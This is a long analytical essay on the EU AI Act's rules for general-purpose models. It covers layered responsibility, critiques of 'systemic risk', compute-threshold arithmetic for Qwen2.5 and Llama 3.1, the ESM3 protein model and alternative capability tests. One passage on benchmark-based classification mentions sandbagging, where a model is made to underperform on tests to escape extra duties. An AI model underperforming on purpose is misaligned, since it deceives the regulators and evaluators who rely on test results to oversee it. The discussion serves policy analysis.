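The case for the Act's design starts with its preamble. Recital 97, which Kaminski and Selbst reproduce, says that models are essential components of AI systems but not systems themselves, because they need further parts such as a user interface. It adds that the model rules still apply once a model is inside a system. A hiring tool built on a language model must therefore satisfy the high-risk rules, while the model inside it must satisfy Chapter V. One practical reason for the model rules, given in Recital 101, is that companies that build on a model need information from its developer.

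EU product law already takes a similar layered approach to vehicles, with rules for tyres as components and for the car as a whole. But a tyre has one known function, so an authority can test it without knowing how the driver will use the car. Defenders of the AI Act's layered design must therefore also argue that some dangers belong to a model whatever anyone builds with it. Recital 110 provides that argument by stating that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

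Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, criticise the result but explain why legislators wanted it. Companies that built AI systems argued that they could not be held responsible for risks arising from somebody else's model. Model developers replied that they could not be held responsible for risks that arise only when somebody puts the model into a particular system. Both arguments had merit, and a law that made only one group responsible would have invited each to blame the other. Legislators also believed that some risks came from the models themselves, and they did not want one model to face conflicting sets of rules depending on its use.

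The most detailed defence is Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026). He calls the Act a hybrid because it combines product-safety regulation with the protection of fundamental rights, and puts duties on model developers as well as on the companies that build and use products. He argues that four principles should decide who has which duty, and that the Act largely follows them.

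The principle of *control* places more responsibility on whoever can shape the AI. A developer chooses the model's architecture and training data, while a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool decides who works with it and whether a doctor checks the result. *Foreseeability* places a duty on whoever can foresee the harm. The developer can expect that some people will use a language model to write malware, but the hospital is better placed to foresee that its doctors will rely too much on the tool.

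*Benefit* works like the polluter-pays rule. A bank that saves money through automated credit scoring, for example, should spend some of it on checking the scores. *Capability* assigns responsibility to whoever can fix the problem. If a model sometimes repeats personal data from its training set, its developer can retrain it or add a filter, but a customer who uses the model over the internet cannot. Only the hospital, however, can test the tool on its own patients.

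On this view, the Act sensibly divides responsibility for even a single requirement. For example, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate. The model developer supplies a sound model and discloses its known limits, the system provider tests the system for its particular task, and the deployer monitors its performance in use.

The same reasoning supports a different supervisor for each layer. Teichmann regards the Commission's role as a deliberate choice, made because model developers are few and often based outside the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, Ireland's authority in effect set the pace of enforcement across Europe, and legislators wanted to avoid a repeat. The Commission also presents the model rules as part of one approach. In guidelines that Meyers and colleagues quote, it says its test for when a company that modifies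 a model becomes a provider is "in line with the risk-based approach of the AI Act".

Teichmann's four principles explain a lot, but they can conflict. He uses control to explain why open-source developers have lighter duties, because they can no longer govern what others do with the weights once they have released them. Developers of open models with systemic risk have lost just as much control, yet the Act does not lighten their duties. Foreseeability and capability can justify that rule. But if the principles can justify either outcome, a legislator cannot use them to choose between the two.

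Chatbots such as ChatGPT also fall into a gap between the layers. A chatbot is a finished product, and therefore an AI system, but it has no single purpose. Under the Act it is a "general-purpose AI system". Kaminski and Selbst point out that this category has no place of its own among the risk tiers, and Meyers and colleagues call it underdeveloped. The layered view works best for a hiring tool built on a model, and less well for chatbots, which prompted legislators to write the model rules.

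### Model rules as a foreign body in product law

Kaminski and Selbst write that the Act treats AI systems like lifts or children's toys when it should treat them as bureaucratic systems for making decisions. Their criticism concerns the high-risk rules, not the rules for models. A credit-scoring program resembles a department that decides who gets a loan, and people usually hold such a department to account by demanding reasons and appealing against its decisions.

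Kaminski and Selbst make a related but separate criticism of the model rules. They argue that general-purpose AI does not fit a law built around intended purpose, citing Boine and Rolnick's article *Why the AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (2025). When ChatGPT appeared, the drafters inserted new provisions into the bill instead of rewriting it. These provisions imitated some of the bill's concepts but used different institutions and means of enforcement. Kaminski and Selbst call the finished Act "a complicated Frankenstein".

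They also think the speed of the work had a drawback. European countries had decades of experience with data-protection law before the GDPR, whereas the AI Act took three years and had no earlier EU law to build on. They predicted that the Act might lack legitimacy and need amending. The EU did amend it in July 2026, but mainly the part on high-risk systems, so the older, product-safety part has so far proved harder to put into effect than the rules for general-purpose models.

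*Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. Ebers, a law professor whose research had the support of the technology industry association CCIA Europe, favours risk-based regulation, in which rules become stricter as risks increase. He argues that genuinely risk-based regulation addresses the risks of applications, not the technology itself, and concludes that the duties for models with systemic risk are inconsistent with it.

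Ebers's argument depends on the meaning of "risk", which Article 3(2) of the Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. One can at least try to estimate how often a hiring tool will wrongly reject applicants from a particular group and how much that will hurt them. But the definition of systemic risk refers to effects on the EU market or on society as a whole, which he says nobody can quantify in the same way. He thinks it is difficult or even impossible to set precise standards for which risks are systemic when a model could be used in any industry. He also considers the threshold of 10^25 operations a political compromise with little evidence behind it.

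Ebers relies here on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which has a known probability, and uncertainty, which people cannot quantify because they do not know what the effects might be. Other scholars have applied a similar idea to the Act. Hacker and colleagues report that Kutterer, and Keller with several co-authors, see the systemic-risk label more as precaution under uncertainty than as a response to identified threats to a clearly defined system.

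That describes the model chapter fairly, but the objection is weaker than Ebers thinks. Governments often act before anyone can calculate a probability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, waiting for good statistics on how often this happens would mean acting far too late. Ebers's complaint that providers have no guidance on what counts as systemic is also out of date, because he wrote before the Code of Practice named specific risks in July 2025.

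Ebers finds similar faults in the rules for high-risk systems. He argues that legislators chose the sensitive uses in Annex III with little evidence and that the Act does not weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Under EU law on medical devices, a manufacturer may sell a diagnostic system whose reasoning nobody can follow if its benefits outweigh that drawback. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same trade-off. By his standard, the Act would not be truly risk-based even without the chapter on general-purpose models.

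Meyers and colleagues approach the matter through technological neutrality, a long-standing principle of EU telecoms and data-protection law. They distinguish three meanings of the term:

- The law treats technologies that do the same job in the same way.
- It is general enough to survive technical change without constant amendment.
- It leaves the choice between competing technologies to firms and their customers.

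The Act's definition of an AI system does well by this measure because it describes what a system does rather than how engineers build it. Meyers and colleagues find even the definition of a general-purpose model largely neutral. They think the Act and the Commission's guidelines lose that neutrality when they sort models by the amount of computation used in training.

Meyers and colleagues are also concerned that the Act assumes fixed roles in a chain from model provider to system provider to deployer. The EU's 2002 telecoms law had a comparable flaw, because it defined communications services in a way that suited ordinary telephone companies. Internet telephony later offered callers the same service under a different arrangement, and they blame the resulting distinction for years of distorted competition. They expect AI agents, which pursue goals with little supervision, to cause similar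 trouble. The same agent might book flights and then screen job applicants, so the rules that apply to it could change with each task. An agent is a finished system, but it can be almost as general as a model, and much of the risk depends on the person who sets its goals.

#### Back to use, or out into a separate law

People who accept this diagnosis can draw opposite conclusions. One is to regulate only uses. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted binding rules for uses and self-regulation for models. Meyers and colleagues think the original framework could conceivably have handled ChatGPT, because a system's provider would have remained responsible whether it built or bought its model, and a product with many purposes would have faced different rules for each.

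They do not recommend going back to this. They would replace fixed roles with general principles of cooperation, especially after release, and they want the AI Office to reconsider the computing thresholds. Their project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and the Belgian telecoms regulator. Ebers would also fix the chapter on general-purpose models. He wants the Commission to use its power to change the thresholds, and codes of practice to address only relevant risks and keep to the Act's wording.

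The other conclusion is that models need their own law. Such a law could drop product-safety terms like "recall" and "placing on the market" and impose duties on developers from the start of training. California passed a law for developers of the largest models in 2025. Teichmann recounts that President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of very large models to notify the federal government and share safety test results, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

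Both remedies have drawbacks. A purely use-based law would bring back the problem of the hiring tool. It would also do little about danger that comes from a model without any product around it, for example after its weights are stolen. A separate law would deal with that danger better, but the hiring tool's builder would still need information from the model's developer, and the two statutes would have to connect at the same point as the two parts of the Act do now. A separate law could mainly change when the duties begin.

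### A misfit older than the model rules

Almada and Petit argue that product safety and fundamental rights, which the Act combined from the start, come from legal traditions with different structures. This argument would hold even if Chapter V did not exist. The second view can give the impression that the Act was coherent until legislators added rules for general-purpose models, which Almada and Petit dispute.

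Kaminski and Selbst argue that product law tolerates some harm, whereas under EU law someone can usually violate a fundamental right without causing a measurable amount of harm. Authorities recall a product after a problem has come to light, which they say makes sense only if a certain number of problems is tolerable. In their view, applying that logic to a program that selects welfare claimants for investigation would permit a certain amount of discrimination.

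Ebers makes the same objection, although he supports risk-based regulation in general. He adds that risk analysis measures harm to society as a whole or to the average citizen, so severe injury to a few people can go unnoticed. Because the EU has no general power to harmonise national laws in order to protect human rights, it based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it remove barriers to trade in the internal market. Ebers doubts that a measure meant primarily to open markets can protect rights well.

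Ebers overstates part of this objection by describing rights as binary, so that an act is either lawful or unlawful. Courts do reach a yes-or-no answer, but for most rights they do so by weighing how serious the interference is against the reasons for it. Gasiola and colleagues, who read the Act as a balancing exercise, are closer to how judges work. A risk assessment can prepare for that judgment but cannot replace it.

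The objection is harder to answer about institutions. Member states have chosen very different bodies to enforce the high-risk rules. In the national plans that Kaminski and Selbst describe, Finland relied on existing product authorities, Italy proposed its cybersecurity agency, and others chose their data-protection authority or created a new body. An office with experience in testing electrical equipment may have little in discrimination law, so the protection of rights may vary between countries.

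The lack of an individual right of redress also makes it harder for cases to reach the Court of Justice. Under the GDPR, people can complain to an authority, sue that authority if it fails them, and sue the company. National courts then refer difficult questions to the Court, which has used these cases to develop strong protection for personal data. The AI Act gives people little beyond the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and to get an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems.

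Kaminski and Selbst add that the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim damages. They conclude that no harmonised liability law supports the Act. That goes too far, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which Teichmann discusses, explicitly covers software and AI. But it deals with injury and damage to property or data, so it would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system but not an applicant rejected by a biased program.

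The model rules do not fix this. They move supervision to the Commission, which, as Kaminski and Selbst point out, is not a human rights body. The Court of Justice has twice struck down the Commission's arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they violated fundamental rights. So the rights objection applies to both parts of the Act and gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

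### Systemic risk, drawn too narrowly

Hacker and colleagues think the EU was right to regulate systemic risk but misunderstood the concept, which it borrowed from finance.

#### What banks and platforms have in common

In the 1930s, runs on local banks spread until they threatened the whole financial system. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk therefore refers to "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". After the 2008 crisis, the EU legally defined systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Whether a bank is systemic depends on whether its failure would bring down others, such as its lenders, rather than on its size alone.

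Hacker and colleagues draw the lesson that regulators should look at the connections between parts. The AI Act focuses mainly on one part, the model, and how capable it is. This contrast is slightly overstated, because bank supervisors also keep lists of individual institutions that need stricter rules, and Annex XIII of the Act takes account of how many businesses use a model. But supervisors score banks on their links to other banks as well as on their size, and the Act has no comparable measure of how models depend on one another.

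The authors prefer the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being

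The DSA covers a platform with enough users even if it is old and technically simple, and whether or not the harm affects the market. It addresses risks that spread among users, while the AI Act addresses risks that pass down the supply chain from a model into products.

The DSA never defines systemic risk. Some scholars cited by Hacker and colleagues fear that its open list of such risks makes the term's meaning depend on political pressure and negotiation with the platforms.

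#### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker and colleagues fill the gap with four criteria drawn from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The first is the scale and scope of the harm. The second is whether the harm is collective, so that it exceeds the sum of what individuals suffer, as when people stop trusting any source of information. The third is whether the harm may be irreversible, and the fourth is whether the system is so complex and interconnected that a local failure can spread unpredictably.

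They then name four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

1. **A single model.** Many products depend on the same model, so one bias in it can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
2. **Several models.** Different firms use models with similar training data or designs, which then fail together. Trading programs that all sell at the same moment would be an example.
3. **A model and a platform.** A recommendation algorithm spreads what a model produces. The authors' example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
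4. **A model and an institution.** A public body or bank builds AI into its decisions. Software that predicts crime from old police records can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods and so entrench past discrimination.

Article 3(65) of the Act is best suited to the first level. At the third level, the preamble presumes that a very large platform that manages its risks under the DSA also meets the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant new systemic risks emerge. On this view, the presumption is acceptable only if companies examine the combination of model and platform. For example, a company that adds AI-written answers to its search engine should examine how the model changes the risks of search and how the reach of search magnifies the model's errors.

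#### The words "specific to"

Their legal criticism focuses on the requirement that a systemic risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, meaning the capabilities of the most advanced models. They consider three ways to read this requirement.

If a risk is specific to the most advanced models only when its type doesn't exist in older ones, almost no risk qualifies, since older models can also discriminate or help with a cyberattack. Requiring only that the risk come from an ability that advanced models have, such as writing text, would include almost every risk. The third reading counts a risk as specific if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models. A model that gives an attacker much more help with a biological weapon than older models did would meet this test.

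Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition but conclude that the reading based on level is correct. This reading is consistent with the Act's general definition of risk, recital 110 and the Commission's guidelines. Oddly, it also means that if old and new models are equally dangerous in some respect, that danger is not systemic, however great it is.

They also object to the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market. A narrow reading would exclude harm to dignity or democracy that has no clear economic effect. They prefer to see the market as a space that law and fundamental rights help create, and they would eventually delete the requirement.

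The paper tests the definition on three cases. It concludes that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, although the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. It also counts environmental damage, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. Hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, are harder to classify because they become rarer as models improve. They are therefore not clearly specific to the most advanced models, unless those models make their remaining errors more convincing.

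Two of the three cases therefore pass the test that the paper calls too narrow. All three pass under the paper's own framework, which suggests that the framework is too broad. The paper explains that an isolated error is not systemic, but it gives no method for deciding when many errors become systemic. A regulator would still need a rule for deciding which companies have to act.

Hacker and colleagues partly accept this. Their most useful proposal is to separate the definition of systemic risk from the rule for who has the extra duties. The law could recognise that older or smaller models also create systemic risks, and still limit Article 55 to models above a certain level of computation or to providers above a certain size. The limit would then be justified by practical reasons, such as sparing small firms or giving companies a clear threshold, and would not imply that other models are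 harmless.

They make a related criticism of the Code of Practice. It tells providers to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it specifies only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them. They fear that providers will concentrate on these four and treat the rest as optional.

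Defenders of two layers can also cite the Grok case in reply. Hacker and colleagues use sexual images as proof that models outside the most advanced group can do serious damage. In 2026 legislators responded to that kind of harm by banning certain AI systems, whatever model they contain. The Act can therefore cover harms that the systemic-risk rules may miss, although it may well not cover hallucinations in an ordinary chatbot, since most chatbots are not high-risk systems.

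### Four questions on which the views part

The disagreement becomes easier to judge when it is broken into questions about how the Act works.

1. **What is the right test of systemic risk?** Defenders of the layered design accept capability as the sign that a model is dangerous in itself. Ebers and Meyers and colleagues doubt that training computation can measure this, now that developers can make smaller models perform like larger ones. Hacker and colleagues would also look at how widely and how tightly society depends on a model.
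2. **Who is responsible when a model becomes part of a product?** Teichmann expects information to flow from the developer to the builder and on to the deployer, with each doing what it is best placed to do. Supporters of use-based rules would leave the main burden with the builder. The layered view is in trouble if builders do not receive what they need, or if companies cannot tell which role they have.
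3. **How does a company prove that it complies?** A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, while a model provider can follow a code of practice. One can see the code as a sensible tool for something with no fixed use, or as a sign that the product-law method does not work for models. For Hacker and colleagues, what matters more is which risks the code makes providers examine.
4. **Do the rules reach a model that nobody has released?** Product law normally begins when a product enters the market, but a developer can use a powerful model internally, or lose it to thieves, before that day. This question is the hardest for the layered view, because a model's capabilities exist before its release while most of the Act's duties depend on it. It is also the best argument for a separate law. The approach of Hacker and colleagues helps less here, since most of their examples involve models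 that many people or institutions already use.

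## Whether computing power and capability are the right test of systemic risk

The Act classifies a hiring tool as high-risk because of its purpose, but it classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk because the model is among the most capable. It treats the computation spent on training as a sign of capability. This works only if more computation makes models more capable and more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have studied the first link closely but know much less about the second.

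### The arithmetic for two models

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Alibaba and Meta have published the necessary figures for two models they released in 2024:

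- Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens: 6 × 7.27 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^13 ≈ 7.9 × 10^24 operations.
- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Both results agree with the estimates of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models. Alibaba's model is about a fifth below the 10^25 threshold, and Meta's is at almost four times the threshold.

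The formula is rough but good enough for a model like Meta's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared it with a more detailed calculation for Llama and found a difference of about 6%. A developer can also estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Chips usually reach between 20% and 60% of their peak during training. At 40%, Meta's cluster would have needed about 67 days to finish training and would have crossed the threshold on the eighteenth day.

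For 23 models with enough published data, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A difference of that size would not change Llama's status, but a chip-based estimate 1.4 times the formula's would put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that providers report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean. For Qwen2.5-72B, that would be about 9.3 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

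### What is hard to count

The formula suits a model trained on a large body of text, but much of what developers now do is different. Under Recital 111, the computing total should include activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, but the recital doesn't specify how to count them.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well. Making the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting the learning alone would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would include the search in the count, because the moves were useful mainly for training that program. For language models, the proportions are less extreme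 but changing. They estimate that one kind of fine-tuning for Llama took about 1% of its computation, while the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the total for its reasoning model R1 after the initial training.

The study would exclude synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another) when other developers could reuse it, partly because it is hard to tell which model wrote a given text. But recital 111 lists synthetic data among the things that improve capabilities, so the study's rule fits poorly with the preamble.

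Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Under the study's approach, the developer counts the computation the teacher uses to produce its answers, but not the computation used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters labels a trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion. Producing the labels takes about 8 × 10^23 operations (two per parameter per token), and training the student takes 6 × 10^22. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, even if the teacher was well above it. The student may be much more capable than that total suggests.

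Computation used when a model runs does not count towards its training total. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before it answers. Giving such a model more time can improve its answers without raising its training total.

Erben and colleagues support the threshold but concede that any precise counting rule gives developers a reason to design around it. For example, if a developer joined ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest. They admit that a company could use this rule to hide computation.

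### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates were trained with 10^25 operations or more, and 22 others for which it cannot rule this out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the total for 2026 is at least 33 and probably much higher. The 33 models come from twelve companies, whereas in 2024 the Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

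Some of these estimates are weak because the developer disclosed too little, and Epoch AI had to work backwards from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose computation it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which was nearly double the true figure and wrongly placed the model above the threshold. An authority can make better estimates because it can demand the provider's records.

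Forecasts of how many models will exceed the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations vary widely. Erben and colleagues made projections for dates up to August 2026 that ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Many models would exceed even a threshold ten times higher. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

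The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by early December 2026, though Hacker and colleagues report that it is already under scrutiny for revision. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26, arguing that the present figure captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it covers only the ten or twenty most advanced models. Their advice does not bind the Commission or represent its position.

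Under that change, Llama 3.1 405B and both listed models from the French company Mistral would lose the presumption. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a number, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26.

There is also an argument for lowering the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so the threshold should fall over time if it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger. But the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024, so the threshold should rise if it is meant to catch the leading models. The choice depends on what the Act means by "high-impact capabilities".

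### What "high-impact capabilities" means

Articles 3(64) and 3(65) together tie systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which seems to exclude a risk that weaker models pose to the same degree. Hacker and colleagues accept this reading reluctantly, partly because Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and very large amounts of computation. Those measures would make little sense if "high-impact capabilities" included abilities that almost every language model has, such as writing text.

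Read literally, Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, since a model need only meet "any" of the article's conditions (ai-act-law.eu). Hacker and colleagues argue instead that the model must also actually pose a systemic risk, because otherwise a model with nearly perfect safeguards would be included merely for being advanced.

The literal reading probably fits the Act better, because Article 52 already deals with this case by letting the provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. That exception would be mostly unnecessary if the Commission had to establish the risk before classifying any model. In practice, the literal reading requires the provider, rather than the Commission, to produce the evidence.

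The reference to the "most advanced" models creates what Hacker and colleagues call a moving target. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. Two years later xAI used about 22 times as much for Grok-3. GPT-4 is still above the threshold, so the Act still presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. But it no longer matches the best models, so it no longer meets the definition, even though it can still do anything harmful that it could do in 2023.

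Erben and colleagues partly defend a relative standard, arguing that a capability may become less dangerous as people build defences, sometimes with the help of newer models. This is plausible for cyberattacks, where software companies can fix the flaws that an older model can find. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine may take far longer to develop than a software patch. The definition does not take into account whether defences have improved.

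### ESM3, a capable model with little computation

ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, shows how danger can lie in a narrow field. A researcher enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which is useful for designing medicines and vaccines. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The company offers the versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters only through its own servers, where it filters requests for safety.

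In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act should cover ESM3 but apparently does not. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective and untested. Other researchers they cite doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger, since an attacker still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

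Their legal argument has four steps.

1. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk, so ESM3 must first meet the definition in Article 3(63). Developers can clearly build it into many other programs. It is less clear that it has "significant generality" or performs "a wide range of distinct tasks". ESM3 can generate sequences, predict structures and identify functions, but all of this is protein science, and the Act does not say whether generality within one field is enough.
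2. The preamble points in both directions. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which favours including ESM3. The examples in recital 99 are models that handle text, audio, images or video. Recital 110, on the other hand, lists biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development among the dangers the rules are meant to address.
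3. The Commission's 2025 guidelines settle the doubt against ESM3. They expect a general-purpose model to have used more than 10^23 operations and to generate language, or images or video from text. The reason they give is that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other medium gives it such a wide range of abilities. Their examples of models outside the rules include those for weather and physical systems.
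4. If ESM3 did count as general-purpose, it would still be below 10^25 operations. But the Commission could designate it under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. That annex mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had thought about such models.

The third step appears to contain a mistake. The paper gives the smallest version's training computation as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, ten times the minimum in the guidelines. But it also reports 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which imply only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations (6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11). The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure probably belongs to that version.

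This matters because the paper focuses mainly on the small version, which anyone can copy. On the corrected figure, the small version meets neither the language nor the computation requirement of the Commission's test. If the Commission dropped only the language requirement, the test would cover the largest version, which is behind the company's filter, but still not the small one.

The fourth step is also uncertain. The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may beat a language model at designing proteins, but it cannot write a contract or a computer program. Whether it qualifies depends on whether the Commission compares models field by field or overall. Annex XIII gives some support for comparing them field by field, since it refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality (each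 kind of input and output).

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 now.
- It could revise its guidelines, for example by accepting generality within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission may designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose.
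- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

The authors consider designation the easiest short-term step and would combine it with new guidelines. An amendment would be slower but sounder, because if a model that only handles proteins is "general-purpose", it is hard to say which large scientific models are not. An amendment would also let the Commission examine the danger without first having to argue about whether a model is general-purpose. None of the four remedies would retrieve the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

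### The threshold as a first filter

Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats computation as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Supporters of the threshold do not claim that computation measures danger. According to the 2025 study he wrote with Erben and others, computation tends to rise with capability, and it is easy to estimate early and for outsiders to check. It also costs a great deal of money, so the rules fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

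The Act largely follows this idea. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it under Annex XIII, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. These provisions answer much of the criticism. The Commission could designate a distilled student model below the threshold if it performed as well as the leading models, and the provider of an older model above the threshold could have it removed from the category by rebutting the presumption.

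Rebuttal and designation work less well in practice than on paper. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when there is no model to test, so an early rebuttal would rest mostly on comparisons with similar models. Designation depends on somebody noticing a model below the compute threshold, which may happen only after its release. It also gives developers less warning than a fixed threshold does. And because only general-purpose models can be designated, the Commission would have to accept that ESM3 is one before it could use the scientific panel's advice or the Annex XIII criteria to designate it.

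### Tests that could replace it

The most developed alternative measures capability directly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another expert study for the Joint Research Centre, would score models on existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A statistical method, principal component analysis, then looks for the few underlying abilities that explain most of the differences in scores. In earlier research that the study cites, three components accounted for 97% of the variation. The method uses the components to weight a model's scores, combines the scores into one number and compares it with a reference model's. The study uses GPT-4o as its example of a reference model but leaves the choice to the regulator.

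A model that did badly on individual tests would not have to take the rest, which would save effort. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updating the tests and the reference model every six months.

This approach would recognise a distilled model that performs far better than expected for its computation. It would also fit the Act's wording, which refers to capabilities and benchmarks. But a company might deliberately make its model do badly to avoid the extra duties, which is known as sandbagging. The study suggests measures to prevent this. The provider also cannot know the result until it has trained the model. And the tests measure general ability, so ESM3 would fail all of them because it cannot read exam questions.

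Another study in the same series proposes counting users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that a model's number of users could indicate how far it may influence society. This measure would suit harms that grow with use, such as bias in a popular chatbot, but it would be a poor guide to the risk from weapons, where a single user may be enough to cause serious harm.

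No single number covers both kinds of harm. The amount of computation is useful for deciding which new models to examine first, because it is known early. Capability tests are better for deciding which models should stay in the category, and the number of users matters most for harms that spread through wide adoption. Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII already allow most of this approach, so the Commission could adopt it without rewriting Chapter V.

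### The intended-purpose test has the opposite weakness

An authority can learn much more about who might suffer harm from a system's intended purpose than from the amount of computation used to train it. If a bank uses a program for credit scoring, the authority knows to look for unfair refusals and can ask how often they happen. It cannot tell which harms to look for from the fact that a company used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model.

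Purpose is easier to manipulate than computation, however. A provider can change a system's purpose by rewriting the instructions and advertising, or can rely on its own assessment to leave the high-risk category, which is the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn of. A company that wants to stay below a computation threshold must give something up, usually capability, or train more efficiently. An authority can also compare the company's computation figures with its chips, electricity use and the model's performance. These checks would expose a tenfold understatement, though perhaps not a twofold one.

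A test based on intended purpose would not cover ESM3 either, because its stated purpose, protein design, is not among the sensitive uses in Annex III, and making a weapon with it would be misuse. This supports the claim that some models are dangerous whatever their providers say they are for, but it does not show that training computation is the best way to identify them.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

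Current evidence that more training computation makes a model more capable is strongest for predicting the next word, the least alarming skill. Across 231 language models, those trained with more computation were clearly better at it. According to Erben and colleagues, the link with average results over many tasks is weaker, and computation does not reliably predict how a model will do on any single task. Helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is closer to a single task than to an average over many.

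The relationship between computing power and capability can change quickly, as results in school-level mathematics show. Models once needed around 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions in a standard test correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, which took about 2% of the computation used in its original training. If the same is true of dangerous skills, a threshold based on computation will miss many models that have them.

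A useful study would take models from the same year whose training computation is known and give them the same tests for the dangers that most concern the Commission, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The testers would have to switch off the safety filters and try inexpensive improvements like fine-tuning, because an attacker would do both. They could then count the dangerous models below the 10^25 threshold and the harmless ones above it. A few dangerous models below the threshold would be tolerable, since it is only a first filter and the Commission can designate those models individually. If many small models matched the largest on these tests, the Commission would have good reason to classify models by test results instead. Repeating the study each year would show whether the threshold should rise or fall.

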